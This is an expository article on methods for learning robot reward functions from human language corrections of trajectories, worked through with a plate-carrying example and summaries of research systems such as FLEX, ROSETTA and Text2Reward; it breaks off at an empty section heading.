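# Learning robot rewards from spoken and written corrections of trajectories

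## Trajectories, rewards and what a sentence of feedback can change

Reward learning from language corrections is a group of methods that let a person adjust a robot's behaviour by talking to it. The person watches the robot do a task and says what should be different, for example "go slower near the glass" or "stay farther from the stove". A program then converts the sentence into a change to the robot's objective, or sometimes only to its current motion. Researchers develop these methods for robots that work close to people, because users differ over how a task should be done and engineers cannot specify every preference in advance. The usual alternative is to have the person watch two attempts and pick the better one.

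### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot goes through in one attempt at a task. For an arm carrying a plate, the states include the position and speed of each joint, and the actions are the commands to the motors. A reward function is a rule that scores trajectories. The robot searches for the trajectory with the highest score and carries it out, so it will behave badly if the rule gives a bad trajectory the highest score.

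Good reward rules are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to express either job as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. This is why researchers try to learn the rule from feedback.

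Most of the work on corrections simplifies the problem with features. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a person may care about, such as speed near a glass or distance from a stove. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₙΦₙ

Here Φ is the list of feature values for the whole trajectory, and θ is the list of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts. The sign of a weight shows whether more of that feature is better (positive) or worse (negative). The robot can compute Φ for any trajectory, but the person's θ is unknown, so learning the reward means estimating θ. Because θ may consist of only a few numbers, a few pieces of feedback can be enough to improve the estimate.

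The weighted sum requires someone to supply the features. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a neural network to score behaviour directly, without those features. This took several hundred to several thousand human judgements per task, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants the robot to carry the plate more carefully.

### The plate and the glass

Suppose a robot carries a plate to a table and passes a glass on the way. Its planner has found four candidate trajectories, which the robot compares on three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: speed near the glass, clearance from the glass, and promptness, meaning how early the plate arrives.

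| Trajectory | Speed near the glass | Clearance | Promptness | Reward with starting weights (0, 0.5, 1) | Reward with the person's weights (−1, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Trajectory A passes close to the glass at high speed. B passes just as close but slowly, and arrives a little later. C takes a wide detour at full speed. D passes the glass as B does, then stays slow for the rest of the trip.

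The robot starts with the weights (0, 0.5, 1), so speed near the glass does not affect the score. A scores 0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9, more than any other candidate, so the robot carries out A. The person's true weights are (−1, 0.5, 1), which match the robot's on clearance and promptness but penalize speed near the glass. Under these weights, B is best. Going from A to B gains 0.5 from the lower speed and loses 0.2 from the later arrival.

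How far does feedback have to move the first weight? Keep the other two fixed and call the first one w. Then R(A) = 0.9 + 0.8w and R(B) = 0.7 + 0.3w. B overtakes A when

0.7 + 0.3w > 0.9 + 0.8w, that is, when w < −0.4.

C never scores higher than A, because it has the same speed and a lower score on the rest, and D never scores higher than B for the same reason. The robot therefore switches to B once w falls below −0.4. At −0.3, the estimate has moved in the right direction, but the robot still chooses A and rushes the plate past the glass.

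The robot also doesn't need the exact value of −1. With w = −0.5 it still picks B, so nobody could tell the two estimates apart by watching it choose among these four candidates. In another kitchen, with other candidates, they might lead to different choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward partly undetermined.

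### Pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise label is a person's answer to the question which of two trajectories is better. Someone with the weights (−1, 0.5, 1) who sees A and B ought to answer B. People make mistakes, though, and they make more of them when the two options are nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, turns this into a formula:

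P(B preferred to A) = exp(βR(B)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A)))]

The probability of choosing an option depends on the rewards only through their difference. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and at β = 0 both options are equally likely. In the plate example, the difference between B and A is 0.3, so the probability that the person picks B is about 57% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 10. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. They showed people clips one to two seconds long and also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because human raters make some errors however large the difference is.

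To learn from labels, a program runs the formula in reverse and looks for the reward under which the recorded answers are most probable. For a perfectly reliable person the probability hardens into an inequality, which Larian and colleagues use for comparisons and corrections alike:

θ·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) ≥ 0

The feature difference between B and A is (−0.5, 0, −0.2), so the label "B is better" means that −0.5θ₁ − 0.2θ₃ ≥ 0. With θ₃ = 1, this again gives the threshold θ₁ ≤ −0.4. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a comparison geometrically, as a flat boundary that divides the space of possible weights and rules out the side where the rejected trajectory would have scored higher. The person has given at most one bit of information and no reason. Someone who doesn't mind speed near the glass but prefers the plate to arrive late would give the same label.

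### Corrections, comparative phrases and descriptions

A correction is feedback that a person gives because the robot's behaviour is wrong, and it can be physical. In an example from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), a robot carries a coffee mug too high above the table and a person pushes its hand down. The push acts on one moment of the motion, but the program smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to fit it, producing a whole trajectory that the person presumably wanted. The program can then treat this trajectory as better than the robot's own, much as if the person had seen both and chosen it.

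With a language correction such as "not so close", the person also rejects the robot's trajectory but doesn't supply a replacement. The program has to find one by grounding the sentence, which means linking its words to the features, objects or motions they refer to. Jeon and colleagues suggest grounding a sentence in all the trajectories consistent with it, so "avoid the rug" stands for every path that stays off the rug. They also model the person as choosing among the sentences available. A robot that never moves would satisfy "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

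A speaker uses a comparative phrase, such as "slower than that" or "move higher", to ask for more or less of something relative to the trajectory just shown. Many corrections are worded this way, but a sentence is a correction because of the speaker's reason for saying it, so "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is also a correction even though it makes no comparison. A comparative phrase gives a direction but usually no amount. For example, "slower than that" said after A fits both B and D, and it does not specify how far below zero the weight on speed should go.

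A description of how two trajectories differ may look much like a correction without expressing a preference. "The second one passes the glass more slowly" can be true whether the speaker is worried about the glass or in a hurry. This matters in practice because researchers train language-grounding systems on such descriptions. In the training data for *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a pair of trajectories can be labeled "move faster" merely because the second is faster, even if users would want the robot to move slowly. A system can learn what "faster" means from such pairs, but they are not evidence that anyone wants speed. The same words become a request only when a user later says them about the robot's own trajectory.

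*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examines what people say when nobody tells them how to phrase their feedback. In the study, 104 pairs of people played a game of ten rounds. One player steered an on-screen robot that collected coloured shapes; the other knew what the shapes were worth and sent chat messages after each round. The messages contained evaluative feedback, which praises or criticises what the learner did ("Not a good move"), in 63% of rounds. They contained descriptive feedback, which names a feature and its value ("The light-blue squares are high valued"), in 34% of rounds, and imperative feedback, which says what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"), in 6%. Descriptive feedback in this sense states a preference, unlike the neutral descriptions in the training data of Yang and colleagues.

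Teachers relied on descriptions early in the game and shifted to praise as their partners improved. This is encouraging for methods built on features, since it suggests that people talk about features when behaviour is poor. However, the game was about which objects to collect, so teachers never had to describe how fast or how near a movement should be.

### What a sentence can change

Suppose the person watches A and says "slower near the glass". The program may lower the reward weight on speed, for example from 0 to −0.6. The robot replans, finds that B now scores highest, and will also pass the glass more slowly next time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changes reward weights in this way. When a driver nudges the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car and says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which weights the sentence concerns and how far they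 should shift, and the program combines that estimate with the evidence from the nudge.

New weights do not help if the robot lacks the relevant feature. For the correction "keep the plate level", none of the robot's three features measures tilt, so two trajectories with the same speed, clearance and promptness get the same score under any weights, even if the food slides off the plate in one of them. The sentence has to change the set of features first. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method for this, called FLEX. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop as something to avoid, widens the feature to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. FLEX uses sentences only to choose the features and learns the weights from demonstrations, on the grounds that demonstrations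 are better evidence of how much each feature matters. QuickLAP does take weights from sentences, so learning them only from demonstrations is a design choice rather than a necessity.

A correction can also change the present trajectory and leave the reward alone. The robot slows down beside the glass and the plate arrives safely, but the reward weights remain (0, 0.5, 1). If the robot planned again, it would still choose A. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, work with vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Their program converts a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a small addition to the robot's commands during that interval. It can replay the addition in later attempts at the same task, but the network does not change, and a new task needs a new sentence.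 For this one plate, changing the weights or only the motion can produce B, but new weights also affect later plans. A misread sentence that changed the weights therefore continues to affect the robot's plans, whereas one that changed only the motion does no further harm once the program discards the addition.

### Origins

Robot controllers traditionally treated a human push as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its planned path. Bajcsy and colleagues argued in 2017 that a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. Their method updates the reward weights by adding a multiple of the feature difference between the pushed trajectory and the planned one. Participants in their user study spent less time and effort pushing an arm that learned this way than one that returned to its original path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and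 colleagues refined the approach to limit what the robot learns by accident from imprecise pushes. Research on learning rewards from pairwise labels also advanced in 2017. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the program construct the pairs of driving trajectories that people compared, while Christiano and colleagues used labels to learn neural-network rewards. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added a question about which feature mattered to the comparison. Researchers had already learned rewards from language commands when Sumers and colleagues extended the approach to unrestricted feedback in 2020. Yang and colleagues extended it to comparative phrases about robot motion in 2024.

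## Turning a sentence into new reward weights

If the robot already has a feature for what the person is complaining about, a program can work out which feature the sentence concerns and then raise or lower that feature's weight. The hard part is deciding how much to change the weight. In the plate example, the weight on speed near the glass has to fall below −0.4 before the robot switches from A to B, but "slower near the glass" contains no number.

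### Regressing sentiment on features

In their 2020 study of linguistic feedback, Sumers and colleagues took the amount from the tone of the message. Their program extracts a sentiment score ζ, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list f of the features that the message is about. How it fills in f depends on the form of the feedback. For a description such as "I think Yellow is bad", f marks the features that the words name. For praise or criticism such as "Good job", f contains the feature values of whatever the learner just did. For "Top left would have been better", it contains the features of the objects in that corner. The program then treats the sentiment as a noisy reading of how much the person values those features:

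ζ = f·θ + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ²

This is a linear regression in which the reward weights θ are the unknowns. The program starts from a prior, a bell curve over each weight that represents its belief before any feedback, and updates the curve after every message. When a message concerns a single feature whose weight has prior mean m and prior variance v, the update is

new estimate = m + [v / (v + σ²)] × (ζ − m)

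The fraction in brackets determines how far one sentence moves the estimate. The estimate moves further when the prior is uncertain (large v) and less when the language is noisy (large σ²).

The researchers tested this in their game about collecting coloured shapes. Each level had 20 objects, worth between −10 and 10 points, spread over four corners. An object's colour showed whether it was good or bad, and its shape showed by how much. The learner had eight seconds, enough to visit one corner. The program interpreted messages using a classifier trained on 685 labelled examples, a list of synonyms for the colours and shapes, and an off-the-shelf sentiment scorer with its output rescaled to run from −30 to 30. With a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5, the fraction is 25/25.5, or 98%, so each sentence moved the estimate almost all the way to the sentence's score. "The light-blue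 squares are high valued" scored +13, which moves the estimate for those squares from 0 to about 12.7, more than any object in the game was worth. This overshoot does little harm if the learner mainly has to know which objects to pick up.

Sumers and colleagues called this version the literal learner. They also built a pragmatic learner with two added rules about what speakers leave unsaid. The first rule treats a message that names something without detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise. The second rule assumes that people mention what matters, so it lowers the estimates for all unmentioned features after each message. The researchers trained a third learner, a small neural network without these rules, on 388 rounds of play between humans to predict the rewards directly from the words and the learner's behaviour.

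Next, 148 new people taught the three programs live. The programs also received messages that earlier teachers had written to human learners. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

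The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own score. Its rules helped most with descriptions. When given only descriptive messages and tested on new levels, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. Live teaching also helped more as the rounds went on, probably because a live teacher can respond to the program's actual mistakes.

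It's less clear that the pragmatic rules would suit corrections of a robot's motion. Someone who exclaims "Your speed near the glass!" is complaining, but a program that treats a bare mention as praise would raise the weight on speed. The person may also not mention promptness because the robot is already prompt enough, and the rule about unmentioned features would then wrongly lower the weight on promptness. The neural network also misread descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data, and many corrections are negative ("I don't like how fast you pass the glass").

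### The regression applied to the plate

Suppose the program's prior for the weight on speed near the glass has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.5, and the other two weights stay fixed. The fraction is then 1/1.5, or two thirds. A general sentiment scorer would need some help with "slower near the glass", since "slower" is neither praise nor blame. Yang and colleagues learn the meaning of such words from examples, but here a simple rule can turn "slower" into a sentiment of −1 towards speed. The new estimate is

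0 + (2/3) × (−1 − 0) ≈ −0.67

With this weight, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.5, so the robot switches to B.

A more polite person says "maybe a bit slower", which the program scores as −0.5. The estimate moves to −0.33, but A still scores 0.63 against 0.6 for B, so the robot rushes past the glass as before and seems to have ignored the request. A second request in the same tone moves the estimate to −0.4, where A and B tie, and a third moves it to −0.43, which produces B. However often the person repeats the request, the regression never moves the estimate beyond −0.5, although the true weight is −1, because mild wording gets the same score whether the speaker has a mild preference or is just being polite.

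General criticism causes a different problem. If the person says only "that was bad", f contains all the feature values of A: 0.8 for speed, 0.2 for clearance and 0.8 for promptness. Sumers and colleagues rescale such lists to add up to 1. If all three weights are uncertain, each with variance 1, a sentiment of −1 changes the weights from (0, 0.5, 1) to about (−0.73, 0.32, 0.27). The robot switches to B, but the weight on promptness has fallen as much as the weight on speed, because A had equal amounts of both. As a result, the robot may take too long on its next errand.

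### Inferring preferences from the choice of words

A speaker could usually have said something else, and the choice is informative. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, use the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. A program that looks only at which flight the customer wants might conclude that they like expensive flights. The customer named the airline and not the price, however, so the airline is probably what matters. To capture this, the researchers model how a speaker with weights θ would produce an utterance u, and then apply Bayes' rule to work back from the utterance to the weights:

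P(θ | u) ∝ P(u | θ) × P(θ)

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability that the speaker would use these words to get the best option currently available. P_reward is the probability that they would use them to describe their general preferences. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives both purposes equal weight.

The two parts can supply different information about the same request. Suppose the person sees all four plate trajectories and says "Do B, the one that's slow by the glass". The words show that speed near the glass matters. Choosing B over D shows that promptness matters too, though the person didn't mention it, because D passes the glass just as slowly and differs from B only in arriving later.

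Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 flight-booking games. In each game, one player had hidden preferences over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. The researchers measured how often the inferred weights picked the best flight from new random sets of three, where guessing succeeds a third of the time. Accuracy was 52.8% for a model that used only the requested flight, 57.8% for one that used only the descriptive content of the words, and 59.1% for the combined model. For comparison, knowing exactly three of the eight weights and nothing about the rest gives 60.2%.

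So most of the benefit came from taking the words as descriptions, and the choice of flight added little on average. The choice became more useful as a game went on, because people tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new choice carried some information about all eight features. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the evaluation used the 91 games in which the players communicated best.

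How far should the robot generalize from a remark? Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study this by comparing instructions, which tell the listener what to do now, with descriptions of what a feature is worth. In their model, a speaker advises a mushroom forager who will make H choices. The speaker can see only the first patch of mushrooms and picks the utterance with the highest value of

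U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the listener would get in the visible patch, and U_future is the average reward in unseen patches. When H is 1, only U_present counts, and an instruction such as "take the spotted red one" works best. As H grows, describing a feature that will matter in other patches becomes more useful, even if no mushroom in the current patch has it.

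People behaved much as the model predicts. The researchers analysed 2,772 utterances from 99 participants who advised imaginary tourists with one, two or four patches to visit. Participants preferred instructions for tourists with a single patch and descriptions for the others. A listener that hears an instruction can therefore infer that the speaker was probably thinking only of the present situation, and generalize cautiously. A program that inferred H in this way earned an average reward of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took every utterance literally. Most of the gain came from instructions, because a literal listener learns nothing from them about patches where the named mushroom is missing.

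For the plate robot, this suggests treating "slow down!" differently from "I don't like you moving fast near glass". The person may have shouted "slow down!" because a child was running past, so it is weaker evidence about the next delivery. The experiment made interpretation easy, though, because participants chose both the feature and the amount from menus, with entries such as "spotted" and "+1". The model also predicted that speakers would exaggerate to steer the listener, for instance by calling a +1 feature +2, but participants regularly picked the true value. The experiment doesn't show whether people are equally accurate when they say "way too fast" to a robot.

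### Language models that write the reward

A list of synonyms can cover a game about coloured shapes, but not everything that people might say in a kitchen. Large language models already relate a great many phrases to speeds, distances and objects, so researchers have used them to write the reward themselves. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 a fixed set of reward terms to adjust:

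R = −Σ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot's state s and action a are from a target ψᵢ, such as a body height. The function nᵢ turns this gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the weight on the penalty. The language model can therefore change a term's weight or its target. After "slower near the glass", it might lower the target speed without changing any weights.

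The system first prompts the language model to describe the desired motion by filling in a template, then prompts it to convert the description into code that sets the reward's targets and weights. A planner then searches for a motion that scores well under the new reward, fast enough for the user to watch the result and comment again. On 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated hand, the system could solve 90%, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills. Without the template, the language model often wrote a reward for an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

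Yu and colleagues also show a user correcting the four-legged robot over several turns. The user first had it stand on its hind legs, then said that the front paws didn't need to stay at a certain height, and finally asked for a moonwalk, explaining that the robot should move backwards at 0.5 m/s while its feet seem to step forwards. Each instruction changed the existing reward, so the user never had to restate the whole task. But the fixed terms limit what users can ask for. The system cannot represent rewards that change over time, and the researchers note that behavior like walking gracefully is hard to describe in words.

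*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes the fixed terms and has GPT-4 write the reward as an ordinary Python program. The prompt describes the robot and the objects as Python classes, which list the quantities the reward can use. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy, the program that controls the robot, by trial and error in simulation. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

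After training, a user watches a video of the robot and comments on it, and the language model revises the code. In a task where a four-legged robot had to lie down, the first policy left it upside down, and one sentence about which side of the torso should face up fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. GPT-4 had written the initial code for that task with a worked example from another task in its prompt. Without the example, the initial code was worse and feedback improved it less. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, but they presumably knew what kind of comment would help.

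*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two approaches, using the same newer language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to write the rewards for both. Text2Reward scored higher than Language to Rewards on four of five walking styles. For a trot, Text2Reward scored 78.1% and Language to Rewards scored 9.8% on a measure that combines staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. This suggests that the fixed terms limited Language to Rewards, though nobody gave spoken corrections in this comparison. *ROOT*'s own method revises its rewards using criticism from a model that watches videos. *REvolve* (2024) instead uses feedback from people, and combines both kinds that this report compares. It keeps a population of reward programs, uses human preferences to decide which ones survive, and gives GPT-4 people's written comments to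 use when modifying the programs.

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents the strongest recent system for handling human comments on robot motion. Earlier systems used several rounds of feedback to approach one fixed goal, but ROSETTA has to adapt after a single comment, and the next comment may change the goal altogether. A first module rewrites the comment as an explicit request, using images of the robot's last attempt and the earlier comments. For "no, get it to the center", it works out what "it" and "the center" refer to and keeps an earlier request to start farther back. A second module divides the task into stages, and a third writes the reward code. After "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the code subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeded 0.02.

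Srivastava and colleagues hired annotators to give 116 comments in five simulated environments. The trained policies had an average success rate of 87%, and the annotators were satisfied after 86% of their comments. The program trained policies from several versions of the reward, and the annotator chose the best one from videos, so these results depended on that choice as well as on the comment. ROSETTA outperformed Text2Reward and a similar system, Eureka, on most kinds of comments, but not on corrections. The researchers expected this because the older systems were designed for corrections.

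### Wrong signs, wrong amounts and side effects

A language model that rewrites a reward can get the sign of a change wrong. If "slower near the glass" raised the weight on speed to +0.67, A would score 1.43 and B 0.9, and the robot would favor the faster trajectory, A, even more strongly. Sign errors are easy to make when the everyday description of a motion doesn't match its direction in coordinates, as in the moonwalk, where the body and the feet appear to move in opposite directions. They are also fairly easy to notice, because the robot does the opposite of what the person asked.

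Errors of scale are harder to avoid because the sentence often lacks the information needed. Yu and colleagues prompted the language model to use its best guess when unsure of a value. The polite request above changed the weight on speed too little, but a language model can also change it too much. At a weight of −3, B still scores highest among the four original candidates, but suppose the planner finds a fifth, in which the robot stops beside the glass and never delivers the plate. With speed 0, clearance 0.2 and promptness 0, this candidate scores 0.1 at any weight on speed. B scores less than 0.1 once that weight drops below −2, so at −3 the robot stops beside the glass. Something similar happened in an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), where a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and the reward was not revised afterward. The code penalized walking faster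 than 1 m/s, which the task did not treat as a mistake, and in effect rewarded the walker for not moving forward at all. In QuickLAP, the driver's nudge reduces this guesswork.

A change can also have the right sign and a sensible size but affect more than the person intended. ROSETTA's speed penalty applied to the whole motion, which was reasonable after a general complaint about speed. If a program responded to "slower near the glass" in the same way, it would also penalize speed on the rest of the trip, which would work against promptness. If the effective weights became (−1, 0.5, −0.2), the best trajectory would be D, which moves slowly all the way to the table. The person would see the robot slow down by the glass, as requested, and might not connect the plate arriving late with what they said.

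Such errors can persist through later revisions. In one ROSETTA sequence, the code set the gripper's target 0.1 metres above the apple it was supposed to pick up. The robot learned the task anyway, so nobody had a reason to complain. After the next comment, the language model copied the offset into the new reward, and this time the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. Such a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed in a regression on a few named weights, because a sentence about speed can only change the weights that the program connects with speed.

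Missing features, such as tilt in the plate example, are also a problem for language models that write code. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of reward methods, notes that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if no available variable measures something that matters.

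## Correcting which features the robot considers

The robot has no feature for tilt, so changing its weights can't teach it to keep the plate level. But a program that can only change weights may still change them, and then the robot learns something the person didn't mean.

Suppose the person levels the plate by hand, which also slows the arm slightly near the glass and delays the delivery. The pushed trajectory's features differ from the planned one's by (−0.1, 0, −0.2). If the program adds this difference to the weights, as Bajcsy and colleagues do with pushes, the weights change from (0, 0.5, 1) to (−0.1, 0.5, 0.8), and a second push of the same kind changes them to (−0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Trajectory A now scores 0.42 and C scores 0.47, so the robot takes the wide detour around the glass with the plate still tilted.

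Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show the same problem on a real arm. The robot had a feature for distance from the table but none for the angle of the cup it was carrying. When a person turned the cup upright, the program changed the weight on distance from the table, and the arm began to oscillate. The researchers' remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain each push u:

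β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is large. Someone who twists the cup may also lower the arm a little, but u is then far from u*, so β is small and the program barely changes the weights.

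This prevents some unintended learning, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright. The approach can also fail when a missing feature correlates with a known one. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, and from such a path the program inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. A person could have named the missing feature by saying "not so close to me."

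### Three ways a feature set can be wrong

A feature set is incomplete if it lacks a feature the person cares about, such as tilt. It can also be over-specified, with features the person doesn't care about, such as distance from a fruit bowl. A feature can also be at the wrong level of generality. If the robot measures clearance only from one particular glass but the person cares about everything fragile, the robot won't account for a vase that someone puts on the table.

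Because the robot learns from few examples, it may not learn to give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero. If the fruit bowl stood beside the glass in every example, avoiding the bowl explains the examples as well as avoiding the glass does, and the robot may give some weight to both. It will then make pointless detours when somebody moves the bowl.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, combine these concerns in a measure of how well the robot's features match the person's:

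match = −min_F Σ ‖FᵀΦ_robot − Φ_person‖² − λ·dim(Φ_robot)

The sum runs over all situations, and F is a linear transformation. The first term measures how closely weighted combinations of the robot's features can reproduce the person's. It penalizes missing features and features that are too narrow, since clearance from a glass can't reproduce clearance from a vase. The second term subtracts λ for every feature the robot has, which penalizes irrelevant ones. A robot can't compute this score, because Φ_person is in the person's head. Bobu and colleagues also consider it unrealistic for designers to list every relevant feature in advance, so the robot has to learn them from the user.

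### Fixing one kind of error

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method for adding missing features to the robot's reward. A person first demonstrates the task by steering the robot through it. The program pairs this demonstration with the best trajectory under its current reward and asks a language model for the one feature that best explains the difference. The language model also writes code to compute the feature. The program then refits the weights, replans, and looks for another feature if the new trajectory is still too different from the demonstration. The person doesn't have to explain anything, so the language model has to guess the reason for the difference.

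In one test, a simulated arm learned to carry coffee around a laptop, and the researchers then moved the laptop. ALGAE scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best. A language model that proposed all the features and weights at once scored 0.61, and the researchers found that it tended to include many irrelevant features. When the arm had to keep away from a person instead, both methods scored 0.53. ALGAE also had help in the simulations, because the program decided when to stop using the true features, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have.

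*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces language-guided abstraction (LGA), a method for removing irrelevant features. Given a task description such as "Bring me a fruit", a language model selects the object types and colours that matter to the task, and the program blanks out everything else in the camera image. LGA is a method for imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrated actions without learning a reward, but irrelevant features cause similar errors there. In a study, 18 people selected the relevant features either from scratch or by correcting the language model's list. Correcting the list took significantly less time, and LGA's selections worked about as well as those people made by hand.

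Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, deal with features that are too narrow. Suppose a person has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot now has to choose among objects it has never handled. Judging by appearance, it might pack a dish scrubber, and judging by the similarity of words, a toothbrush. GIFT has a language model compare the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories and summarize the person's intent, for example "pack art supplies". The language model then matches each new object to a familiar one that plays the same role under this intent, or to none. Molding clay is an art supply, so the program treats it as a paintbrush and reuses the old reward R:

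R_new(τ) = R(f(τ))

The function f replaces the new objects in trajectory τ with their familiar counterparts. The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects and measured how often the reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on the two harder ones. However, the language model is unpredictable in how general an explanation it gives. For example, "Set aside painting supplies" would also explain why someone packed a paintbrush, but it would leave out the clay.

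### Three edits after one sentence

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, which combines all three kinds of edit and bases them on what the person says. In one example, a robot arm carries a full cup across a table, and a person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot has a feature for distance from a wooden bowl but none for the laptop. FLEX gives a language model (GPT-4o) the task, the new correction, any earlier corrections and a description of the scene. The description lists each object's properties, such as rectangular, metal and electronic for the laptop, and lightweight, metal and electronic for a phone.

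In the first operation, ADD, the language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. Here they don't, so the language model names one new feature, distance from the laptop, and writes a Python function to compute it. According to the prompt, the program using the features will receive only their values, not the person's words. The prompt also includes a warning against adding a feature just because an object is in the scene.

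GENERALIZE first identifies the intent behind the correction, which here is to protect devices from liquid. The language model then checks whether this intent applies to each feature and, if it does, restates the feature using a property from the scene description. "Metal" and "electronic" both describe the laptop, but only "electronic" fits the intent, so the feature becomes distance from electronic objects. This also covers the phone, which the person never mentioned. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, says language models can make this connection because people have written so often about ruining phones and computers with liquid.

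MASK checks each feature separately to decide whether it belongs to the smallest set that the robot needs. Distance from the bowl does not belong, so FLEX deletes it. The researchers got more consistent results this way than by checking the whole list at once.

ADD runs first so that GENERALIZE can widen the new feature straight away, and MASK runs last so that it is applied to features in their final form. Suppose the robot already has a laptop feature and the person says "Don't spill on my phone too". If MASK ran first, it might delete the laptop feature as irrelevant to phones. Once GENERALIZE has widened that feature to all electronics, it covers phones too, so there is a clear reason to keep it.

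Demonstrations then set the weights. FLEX assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the higher its reward:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, extended from two trajectories to all possible ones. The program looks for weights under which the demonstrations are probable, but it needs the right features first. In the plate example, suppose B tilts the plate by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person demonstrates a level version of B. Without a tilt feature, the formula makes the two versions equally probable under any weights, so the program can't learn anything about tilt from the demonstration. If the program has a tilt feature with a weight of −2, the level version is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the tilted one.

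### Tests of FLEX

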